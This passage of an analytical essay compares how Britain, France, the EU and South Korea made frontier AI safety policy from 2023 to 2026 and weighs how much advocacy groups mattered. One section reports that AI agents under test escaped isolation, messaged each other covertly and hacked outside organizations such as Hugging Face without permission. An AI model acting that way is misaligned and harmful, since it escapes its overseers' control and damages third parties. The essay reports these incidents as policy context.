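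Public alarm is another possible explanation. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as panicked when Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, after the declaration and as chatbots such as ChatGPT were spreading. Alarm explains why so many governments became interested at once, but not why Britain alone offered to host the summit.

Britain left the European Union in 2020, so it had no vote on the AI Act, and a summit gave it another way to influence the rest of the world. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* notes that Sunak wanted the country to be a world leader in AI governance. The article is mainly about the dismissal, shortly before the summit, of eight advisers who had been expected to scrutinize how public bodies used algorithms. Sunak seems to have already decided to concentrate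 on extreme risks, then kept the advisers who shared that interest and let others go. If so, this is a case of reverse causation, in which the safety researchers around him were partly a result of his decision.

These explanations are compatible. Sunak's interest and ambitions, together with the alarm over ChatGPT, could well have led to a summit and some kind of testing body without any British safety organizations. But the body seems less likely to have focused so quickly on severe risks, or to have recruited researchers who could test for them, without the community of such researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and London.

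### AI safety organizations in France

France had its own advocates, but most of them came too late to affect its position in November 2023. CeSIA, the Paris safety center, announced its launch in December 2024. Pause IA is the French branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models. PauseAI only began in the Netherlands in the spring of 2023, so a French branch could have had a few months at most to organize before the dispute in Brussels. Institut Montaigne had already made its proposals in April 2023, and it probably had better access to ministers than either group.

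By November 2026 the French organizations were more visible. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and Ifri, a French institute of international relations, signed a declaration alongside governments, companies and other civil society organizations, according to ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA que pongan en riesgo* (2026). Their signatures do not show that they helped write it.

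So France is a reasonable example of a country where AI safety advocates had little presence in 2023, but a weaker one by 2026. If French policy also became stricter over those years, the growth of the French organizations is one possible reason, but global developments could also have contributed.

### Laboratories, industrial policy and Brussels

Britain and France each had a prominent laboratory, so the presence of one cannot by itself explain why their policies differed. But the laboratories had different interests. Google had bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014, and a company of Google's size could easily handle government testing of its models. Mistral AI was founded in Paris in 2023 and was trying to catch up with much richer American rivals. Duties that Google could assign to an existing department might have occupied much of Mistral's staff.

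Mistral also had unusually good access to the president. Its co-founder Cédric O had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs, and according to Fortune (2023), he led the company's lobbying and was a close ally of Macron. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023. An article in Social Europe argues that O played a key role in persuading the French government to oppose regulation of foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, goes further, claiming that Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" through privileged access to their governments.

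This evidence is about as good as the evidence on Sunak's advisers, and it has the same weakness. In both countries, well-placed people wanted a policy, had access to the leader and saw him adopt something close to it, which does not prove that they caused it. The claim that Mistral changed French policy therefore deserves about as much confidence as the claim that the safety network changed British policy. Italy's position also suggests that Mistral does not fully explain France's, because Italy took the same side as France and Germany without having a laboratory as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

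Macron might have resisted the draft even if O had never worked for Mistral. He had launched a national AI strategy in 2018, five years before Mistral existed, and the French state has long tried to build up national champions in important industries. In his December 2023 speech he celebrated Mistral's latest model and fundraising as French genius and claimed that France was neck and neck with Britain. Before the 2025 summit he called for "technological patriotism", by which he meant buying French and European AI wherever it existed, and warned that Europe might regulate itself too heavily to innovate.

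France's membership of the European Union made the two countries' choices look more different than they were. Sunak could express his views on frontier AI by founding a new institution, without having to vote on a law. Macron's government had to take a position on a detailed bill that others had written. If Britain had still been a member, its ministers would have faced the same bill, and a government that preferred voluntary testing might well have joined the French side, though nobody can know. The November 2023 contrast therefore partly reflects the different decisions the two governments faced.

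These explanations can account for why France was more reluctant than Britain in 2023, but not for why it later changed its position. Mistral, its ties to Macron and the tradition of industrial policy were all still there in 2026. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports that in June of that year Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "marketing of fear" and of wanting regulation to keep competitors from catching up. Yet by November Macron was calling for audits of AI before its release.

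### Britain declines to sign in Paris

Britain did not sign the statement from the 2025 summit. The government's spokesperson said the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance", an objection Olson thought sensible. At face value, the refusal suggests that a country with strong safety institutions was holding out for something better.

But the United States also refused to sign, for nearly the opposite reason. Its vice president, JD Vance, complained of excessive regulation. A British government that wanted good relations with Washington had a motive not to sign, whatever it thought of the text. In the same week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and stressed that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that its focus had always been on security. Fortune (2025)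 pointed out that Sunak had also asked the institute to study effects on society, such as bias and the manipulation of public opinion, and that the institute had invited grant applications on these effects.

The refusal is therefore weak evidence about advocates' influence in either direction, since Britain might have declined without them in order to stand with the Americans. The episode is more useful as a warning about counting signatures. Britain would rank below France in 2025 on a list of signatories to international AI statements, even though most safety advocates thought the statement was poor. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy organization, called such ambiguous pledges a step backward.

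Britain's AI safety organizations did not shrink between 2023 and 2025, but its government talked less about extreme risks and more about growth and national security. This suggests that the presence of advocates does not determine policy by itself. The government's AI Safety Institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government, which is some evidence that advocates gain more from an institution than from a prime minister's speech.

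### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without OpenAI's permission. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 of them to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* summarizes the independent review of the incident and also reports that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases in which their own agents left testing environments and hacked other organizations.

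The news reached Britain and France at the same time, and neither country's advocates had caused it, so it was close to a common shock. If governments respond to events regardless of what their advocates do, both should have acted. If advocates determine how a government responds, Britain should have done more than France, or at least something different.

France reacted quickly. In a speech in August, Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot described the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as a case of the creature escaping its creator. According to KultureGeek's *La France reconnaît que l'Europe "a pris du retard" sur l'IA*, he asked for models to be evaluated before deployment and monitored afterward, and for incidents to be reported and information shared between states. He added that none of this should hold back innovation. Less than three years earlier, the French government had been resisting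 binding rules for the same kind of model.

Other governments also acted. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 22 September twenty countries issued a statement at the United Nations that mentioned AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They proposed that members explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The signatories included Germany, France's ally in 2023, as well as Finland, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey. These countries differ widely in how many AI safety organizations they have, and the most obvious thing they shared was exposure to the same news. Like any method-of-agreement comparison, this one leaves open whether advocates helped in some of them.

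The shock was not equally strong in both countries, however. Numerama counts Hugging Face, an American company with French founders, as part of the French AI scene, so the attack may have felt closer to home in Paris. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that in October a cyberattack that France blamed on Iran defrosted refrigerators at some 700 retail sites. The article does not connect this attack with AI agents, but it gave French ministers another reason to worry about computer security. In late November, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. That attack could have influenced the British prime minister's statement, which came later, but not Macron's meeting on AI safety, which had already taken place.

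Some of France's shift also began before the incidents. Macron's November meeting followed up on talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Those talks might have led nowhere without the attack, but since they came first, the incidents may not explain all of France's shift.

### The Paris Call and the four guardrails

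On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about fifty government leaders, company heads and researchers, some in Paris and some by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of frontier models. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories present the declaration as a continuation of earlier agreements, including the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. Developers promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, to publish known risks and to build in ways to shut the models down. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm. The evaluations are to cover cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

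The Call is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. Signing was a smaller change of position for Mistral than it seems, because France had proposed voluntary commitments in 2023 as the alternative to law. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

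Macron went further on certification. In a video described in Focus' *ИИ нужно проверять, как игрушки*, he argued that AI should undergo an audit and prior certification, roughly as toys do, and praised Mistral as one of the few companies in the world that build frontier models. He made a narrower and more specific proposal in an interview with the newspaper *Les Echos*. According to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), companies would accept audit and certification before putting models in the hands of children. He also promised to promote a European regulation and described the effort as the beginning of regulation for frontier AI. The companies' forthcoming commitment on children was voluntary, and a French law would first have to go through Brussels, as Clubic's *Chatbots, jouets connectés* explains. It is also easier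 to win voters' support for protecting children than for licensing frontier models, so the toy comparison should not count as a firm proposal for licensing.

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister, warned a committee of Parliament about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He called for international agreement on four "guardrails". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the guardrails and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

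| | Paris Call | Macron on certification | Burnham's guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Independent experts evaluate models, and the signatories publish results that are not sensitive | Audit and certification before release, at least for models that reach children | Independent experts check that developers are managing the risks |
| Openness | Developers publish known risks and give early warning of serious incidents | No specific proposal | Developers tell governments and the public what they know and report incidents quickly |
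| Human control | Developers build in ways to interrupt a model | No specific proposal | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
| Intended form | Voluntary declaration | European regulation | International agreement through the G20 |

The Call and the guardrails are very similar, and neither creates a duty that a court could enforce against a developer. Macron was more demanding than Burnham on certification, at least in his wording, although France had the weaker presence. The two leaders chose different forms in good part because Macron could work through the European Union and Burnham could not.

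Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Burnham joined the November meeting remotely and offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute. But Britain does not appear in press lists of the governments that signed the Call. ABC Color and BetaKit both list Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and Global News also mentions Japan. Britain's absence is unlikely to reflect a serious disagreement about safety, because the guardrails closely match the Call. This is a second case in which counting signatures would rank Britain too low.

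### Events or preparation

The two governments responded similarly, which supports the view that events moved them both. France had fewer advocates, a laboratory with access to the president and a long record of putting industry first, yet it produced the same list of measures three weeks before Britain did. This suggests that a government can take such risks seriously without a large advocacy community. The company heads had also changed their public position by then. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called in September for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had supported him, so leaders in both countries were hearing the warning from the industry.

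A difference-in-differences calculation would even give a negative estimate for the effect of presence. If a researcher scored only the government's own stated policy, Britain might get 4 out of 10 in early 2025 and 5 at the end of 2026, while France went from 2 to 4. Subtracting France's rise of 2 from Britain's rise of 1 gives an estimated effect of −1 for the stronger presence. These scores are invented, but any reasonable ones would show France changing more, because it started from further back. Britain had already taken the easy steps, and its next one was a statute. The parallel trends assumption is not believable when one country had so much more room to move.

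The argument for earlier presence concerns what Britain could do once it decided to act. Burnham relied on advice from the AI Security Institute as well as news reports. He asked the institute to publish the letter in which it had briefed him, and he told the committee that the institute believed, though without certainty, that capabilities could exceed people's ability to control them. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, shows how much of his case came from that advice. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. Measuring such a trend takes repeated tests over a long period, so a government that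 began in July 2026 could not have had the measurement by November.

Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer, also links the advice to Britain's earlier advocacy. Her GovAI profile, *Jade Leung*, records that she helped to found GovAI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later led governance work at OpenAI. An organized AI safety community produces careers like hers, but this does not show that she changed Burnham's mind. He had other reasons to speak about AI that Monday, since he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before his statement and a government department was under attack.

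Crediting British advocates with the 2026 statement requires believing both that they shaped the institute in 2023 and that the institute's advice changed what Burnham said. If the first claim has a 60% chance of being true, and the second has a 60% chance if the first is true, there is a 36% chance that both are true. These figures are only illustrative, but an account of influence that depends on several uncertain steps is always less certain than any one of them. There is a better case for the smaller claim that the institute's existence allowed Burnham to offer other countries testing expertise and promise draft standards before the G20 met in Miami, all within days of his conversations with the laboratories.

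France benefited from the same work, which again complicates the comparison. The signatories of the Paris Call intend to build their common evaluations on the international network of safety institutes, and Britain's was one of the first. They also cite the Seoul commitments, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. If British advocates helped start that process, this is another case of spillover, because France's score includes some of their influence.

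## Binding law in the EU and South Korea but not in Britain

Neither the Paris Call nor Burnham's guardrails put a legal duty on any developer. By December 2026 the European Union and South Korea each had a frontier AI law. Britain did not, even though it had one of the largest concentrations of AI safety organizations in the world. These three cases can test whether a strong organized AI safety presence is sufficient for a frontier AI law, and whether some presence is necessary. One clear case of a strong presence without a law would refute the first claim, and one clear case of a law without any presence would refute the second.

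### Labour's promise of binding rules

British governments have long preferred to let existing regulators deal with particular uses of AI, and not to regulate how models are developed. Even Sunak, who was alarmed about the risk of extinction, said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace this preference from about 2016 through four prime ministers. They wrote the history for GovAI and recommend a new regulator for the most advanced AI, so they have a stake in the question, but they give advocates little credit for legislation.

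Labour promised to go further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, which committed it to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Advocates wanted something like this, but Labour, as the opposition party, also had its own reason to propose it and might have done so without them. Sunak's summit had been a success, and the lack of a law was the easiest thing to criticize about it. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements and mocking Sunak as an "inaction man", as Ritchie and colleagues recount.

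Once in office, Labour mentioned legislation for the most powerful models in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, but did not commit to a particular bill. *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion article in Computer Weekly, reports that a draft bill expected at the end of 2024 did not appear, that a consultation the government had signalled for late 2025 did not appear either, and that by spring 2026 there was no sign of a bill for the next session.

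The government had at least worked on a bill. According to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report, the original plan was a narrow law requiring companies to submit large language models to the AI Security Institute for testing. This would have made the voluntary arrangement from Bletchley mandatory. Ministers postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle, by then technology secretary, said he would later introduce a "comprehensive" bill that also covered copyright. That tied the testing rules to a bitter dispute between AI companies and musicians, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, over whether models could train on their work without permission.

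The comprehensive bill never came, and the work on compulsory testing lapsed. In 2026 the government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for that work. AI kept some standing in government, because Burnham gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place in the Cabinet. Burnham later told MPs that others had to persuade him to do so and that he was "extremely relieved" they had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

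Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in 2024, so it could have passed a testing law. In Kitschelt's terms, Britain is a strong state, where a missing law usually means that ministers chose not to pass one. Britain is a good counterexample to the claim that the presence of advocates is sufficient, because it had advocates and a governing party that had promised the law, but it still has no law.

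The advocates' presence changed much less than the policy did, so it cannot explain both the promise and the retreat. Their access to ministers did change, however, in a way that a count of organizations would not show. *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024), a post from the American think tank AEI, reports that within weeks of the election the new government had canceled £1.3 billion of planned AI investment and dismissed Nitarshan Rajkumar, a senior policy adviser who had co-founded the safety institute.

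### The campaign for a ban

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI powerful enough to escape human control), had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025. At the time it was asking for an independent regulator and a licensing system that would cover the training of very large models. With Labour politicians, its staff could simply ask the government to keep its promise.

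The campaign then turned to specific bills. In spring 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centers in an AI emergency. ControlAI and 11 MPs backed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government rejected the idea.

On 8 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had written it with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and had announced in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that sympathetic lawmakers would soon introduce it. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can disable or get around the human authorities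 responsible. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help build such a system.

A definition based on effects avoids a computing threshold that may soon be out of date, but it is hard to apply before a model exists. Although a developer can add up the computation it plans to use, it cannot easily predict whether the finished model will be able to outwit a government. Most of the bill's practical effect would therefore come from the rules on precursors.

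Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through the G20. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Sobel writes in PoliticsHome that over 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's wider call for binding regulation. If all of them sit at Westminster, they make up fewer than one in ten members of the two houses.

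These figures show that ControlAI reached many lawmakers and that a substantial number were willing to support it in public, but not how many changed their minds. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI risk are more likely to be worried about it already, and those who support a campaign after a briefing might have done so anyway after reading the news. The attack on Hugging Face and similar disclosures by other laboratories came after the amendment, which had 11 backers, and before the letter, which had more than 70 signatures, so it is hard to separate the effect of the briefings from that of the news. The two numbers are also not strictly comparable, because only MPs could back the amendment, while peers signed the letter too.

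ControlAI could have produced better evidence by choosing at random which MPs to approach first. It could then have compared how often the MPs approached in the first six months signed letters or asked questions with how often those still waiting did. The difference would have been a fair estimate of what the approach achieved. It would still not have measured the effect on law, because backbenchers can sign a letter easily and ministers can ignore 70 signatures.

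The case for crediting ControlAI with the bill itself is much stronger, because ControlAI wrote the text. It did so in advance, as Whittlestone recommends advocates do in quieter times. Without ControlAI, MPs would probably still have demanded action in September 2026, but they would have been less likely to have a complete bill to support.

### Why ministers declined

The government did not support the bill, though it was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Without government support the bill had little chance, because backbenchers' bills compete for a small amount of parliamentary time. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such bills rarely become law and often serve to put pressure on ministers. The fate of Sobel's bill is therefore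 weaker evidence about the advocates' influence than the fate of Labour's own testing law, which ministers could have passed.

Narayan gave his reasons at the Labour Party conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying that Britain lacked the energy and data centers to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

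Lawyers doubted the second reason. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that the minister was overstating the position. A developer can lawfully train on material that it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission usually risks a civil lawsuit from the owners rather than prosecution. British courts have not settled the matter either. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

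Even if Narayan were right about copyright and data centers, his argument would apply only to Sobel's bill. Labour had promised to regulate the companies that make the most powerful models. Those companies mostly train their models abroad and sell them to British customers, and copyright law doesn't require them to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it.

In other replies, ministers again point to existing regulators and the AI Security Institute. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records that when Narayan was asked in May 2026 whether voluntary commitments were enough, he cited rules that apply where AI is used and new powers over chatbots. In September Lord Goldsmith, a signatory of the letter to Burnham, asked about an international regulatory approach to superintelligence. The reply in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated that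 existing regulators handle most AI at the point of use and described the institute's work with its foreign counterparts.

The institute is probably the advocates' greatest success in Britain, but it may have made a law less likely. If companies voluntarily let it test their models, ministers can say they are dealing with the risk without confronting the companies. The institute has also produced much of the evidence for regulation, so overall it could have made a law either more or less likely.

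Narayan's tone changed somewhat in October, after further incidents. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even the proposal on incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffered an attack.

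This had not changed by early December. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which implies that MPs did not debate the bill on the 13th. Lake, a Welsh MP, used the debate to call for binding rules. When Burnham announced his guardrails at the end of the month, the Prime Minister's Office listed a Cabinet committee, £500 million for purposes that included testing and cyber defense, and the existing cybersecurity bill, but did not mention a frontier AI law.

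### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 set rules for uses such as screening job applicants and helping to run power grids, but had no specific rules for the general-purpose models that later dominated the debate. The European Parliament added rules for these models in June 2023. The final act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, sets two levels of duties for them.

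Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Some of these duties are lighter for open-source models. Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 800 years to reach that total, but 10,000 such chips would need only 29 days:

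10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

Ritchie and colleagues note that only a handful of models were above this threshold when legislators first considered it. Because the threshold only roughly indicates which models may be dangerous, the act lets a developer argue that its model is an exception and lets the Commission add smaller models that are unusually capable.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the models against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15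 million, whichever is higher.

Because the act is vague about how to test and when a risk is acceptable, the EU had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to examine four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Signing is voluntary, but the act's duties are binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

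### Advocates in Brussels

The EU counts in this comparison as a place where AI safety advocates were active before the law passed. The Future of Life Institute had pressed since 2021 for the act to cover general-purpose systems, and had staff who followed the negotiations full time. The Future Society, another nonprofit concerned with severe AI risks, also worked on the act in Brussels. These organizations were tiny compared with technology companies' lobbying operations, but they started early, when few others cared about how the bill treated general-purpose systems.

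The EU would almost certainly have passed an AI Act without AI safety advocates, since the Commission had planned one for years out of concern for consumers and fundamental rights. It would probably also have added some rules for chatbots after ChatGPT appeared. Advocates are more likely to have influenced the decision to create a separate category for models with systemic risk. Researchers at GovAI and elsewhere had argued in 2023 that governments should concentrate on the few most powerful models and leave most companies alone, and the EU adopted much the same idea within months. However, negotiators could have chosen it simply as a compromise, because Parliament wanted to regulate all foundation models while a group of governments led by France opposed regulating any.

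The evidence is more direct for the Code of Practice, because its authors are known. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures to reduce risk. One of his two deputies was Nitarshan Rajkumar, the adviser the British government let go in 2024. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, one of the three who wrote the history of British policy, was a deputy chair of the group on how companies should govern risk internally. All three helped write the text, but the Commission and the companies also shaped the drafts over several rounds, and the code could only add detail to duties that the act had already created.

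Britain and the EU are difficult to treat as separate cases because people who built their careers in Britain's AI safety community failed to get a law passed there and then helped to write the EU's detailed rules. A comparison would count this as a failure for British advocates and a success for European ones.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is the better test of whether advocates are necessary. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, during the turmoil that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted in favor. The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

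Most of the act promotes the industry by supporting research, data centers and training. It also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. A clause on systems trained with very large amounts of computation makes it a frontier AI law. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

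The government set the threshold by decree at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and added conditions on how advanced the system is and how much it could affect people. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need more than nine months to reach it. No Korean model was known to have reached the threshold when the act took effect, so if the duty applied to any companies, they were foreign.

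| | European Union | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI law | AI Act, in force from August 2024 | AI Basic Act, in force from January 2026 | None |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions | None |
| Safety duties on developers above the threshold | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | None; companies allow testing voluntarily |
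| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won | None |
| Organized AI safety presence when the law passed | Moderate | Slight | Strong throughout |

Light penalties make the Korean law much weaker than the EU's, even though both count as frontier AI laws. The maximum fine in South Korea is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a developer that neglects the safety duties faces it only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

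The act was pushed mainly by the science ministry, members of both main parties, and companies that wanted public support and predictable rules. The Assembly merged 19 bills into one. Korean civil society groups were also active, but they focused mostly on privacy, discrimination and workers' rights, and they complained that the act did too little to protect people. South Korea seems to have had at most a few small groups devoted to severe AI risks at the time, none comparable to ControlAI or GovAI, and there is no good evidence that any of them influenced the bill.

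The Assembly seems to have borrowed from several places for a law it wanted for its own reasons. Korean legislators had been proposing AI bills since 2020, before the Commission published its draft. The act's high-impact uses resemble the EU's high-risk ones, and foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative, as several EU laws also require. But unlike the EU's act, the Korean one bans no uses of AI, and the figure of 10²⁶ matches the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order rather than the EU's.

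South Korea was also exposed to advocacy from abroad. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the major developers promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to keep the risks from their frontier systems tolerable. Seven months later, the National Assembly passed a law requiring developers to assess and reduce such risks. If British advocates helped to start the series of summits, South Korea's case shows only that a country can pass a frontier AI law without advocates of its own, not what would have happened if no country had them.

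### Habit, markets and Washington

Legislative habit explains part of the pattern. The EU has a small budget and few civil servants for its size, so it acts mainly by writing rules. South Korea often passes a "basic act" when it wants to promote an industry, and an AI act fitted that practice. British ministers have repeatedly chosen guidance and existing regulators. Habit is a weaker explanation for Labour's promise to break with that approach in 2024, and for the Online Safety Act of 2023. That act imposed extensive duties on American social media companies, so Britain can evidently regulate technology by statute when ministers want to.

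Another explanation is market size. A company that withdrew from the EU would lose access to about 450 million people, so the EU can impose costly rules with less fear that companies will leave. Ritchie and colleagues list this power among the things Britain lacks. But South Korea has fewer people than Britain, about 52 million, and still passed a law. A government may need a large market to threaten heavy fines, but it doesn't need one to pass a mild law like South Korea's.

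Fear of offending Washington is the best-supported explanation for Britain's delay. Kyle spoke of treating technology companies with "a sense of humility" because they outspent the British state on innovation. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government feared losing American investment, and Mediafax reported that it postponed the testing bill to align with Trump. Ministers seldom admit their motives in full, but these accounts agree with one another and fit the timing.

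Timing helps explain why South Korea passed a law even though it too depends on the United States for defense and trade. Both the European and the Korean laws passed before Trump returned to office in January 2025, when the American government was itself asking developers to report their safety tests. Britain was still drafting its narrow bill. If Labour had introduced it in the autumn of 2024, it might well have passed, and all three places would have had a law. South Korea's low fines and grace period also gave American companies less to complain about.

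Timing cannot fully explain Britain's lack of a binding law, because Labour had six months in office before Trump's inauguration and did not pass one. The dispute with musicians over copyright, the wish for economic growth and the convenience of a voluntary institute all made delay easier. These reasons have little to do with how many advocates Britain had.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Britain had a strong presence of AI safety advocates but no binding frontier AI law, so a strong presence is not sufficient. South Korea passed such a law, and if its domestic presence was as slight as it appears, a local presence is not necessary either. Neither case is much evidence for or against the more plausible claim that advocates make such a law more likely, just as smoking makes lung cancer more likely even though many smokers never get it and some nonsmokers do.

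Suppose a place where AI safety advocates have a strong presence has a 30% chance of passing a frontier AI law within a few years, and a place without one has a 10% chance. Advocates would then triple the chance, which would be a very large effect. Yet a country with a strong presence would have a 70% chance of not passing a law, which is the outcome in Britain. Among ten countries without a strong presence, deciding independently, the chance that at least one would pass a law is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A case like South Korea would therefore be likely even if advocates had this large an effect.

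The choice of cases also affects the answer. Under a rival to this hypothesis, every place has a 20% chance of passing a binding law, whether or not it has advocates. If the EU and Britain count as having advocates and South Korea as having none, the probability of the three outcomes is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021 if advocates matter and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 if they don't. These three cases alone count slightly against the advocates' influence. Adding ten countries with neither advocates nor a law reverses the result, because each of those outcomes is more likely if advocates matter (0.9 compared with 0.8). The evidence from all thirteen cases favors influence by about two to one.

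However, those ten countries should not get full weight in the calculation. A country with no AI safety organizations usually also has no leading laboratory, few officials who understand the technology, and little hope of making an American company obey its rules. Any of these could explain why it has no AI law.

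## National safety institutes compared

Far more governments have founded a safety institute than have passed a frontier AI law, so researchers who study institutes can compare ten countries instead of three. The institutes also differ in measurable ways, such as their budget, their staff and whether AI companies let them test models before release.

### Ten countries in order of founding

| Country | Founded | Budget and staff | Access to unreleased models | Organized AI safety presence at the time |
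|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Agreements with four large developers; early access to Anthropic's Mythos | Strong |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year plus a loan; less than a third of Britain's staff | Voluntary agreements with leading developers | Strong |
| Japan | February 2024 | Not found | Joint tests with Britain; no early access to Mythos | Not found |
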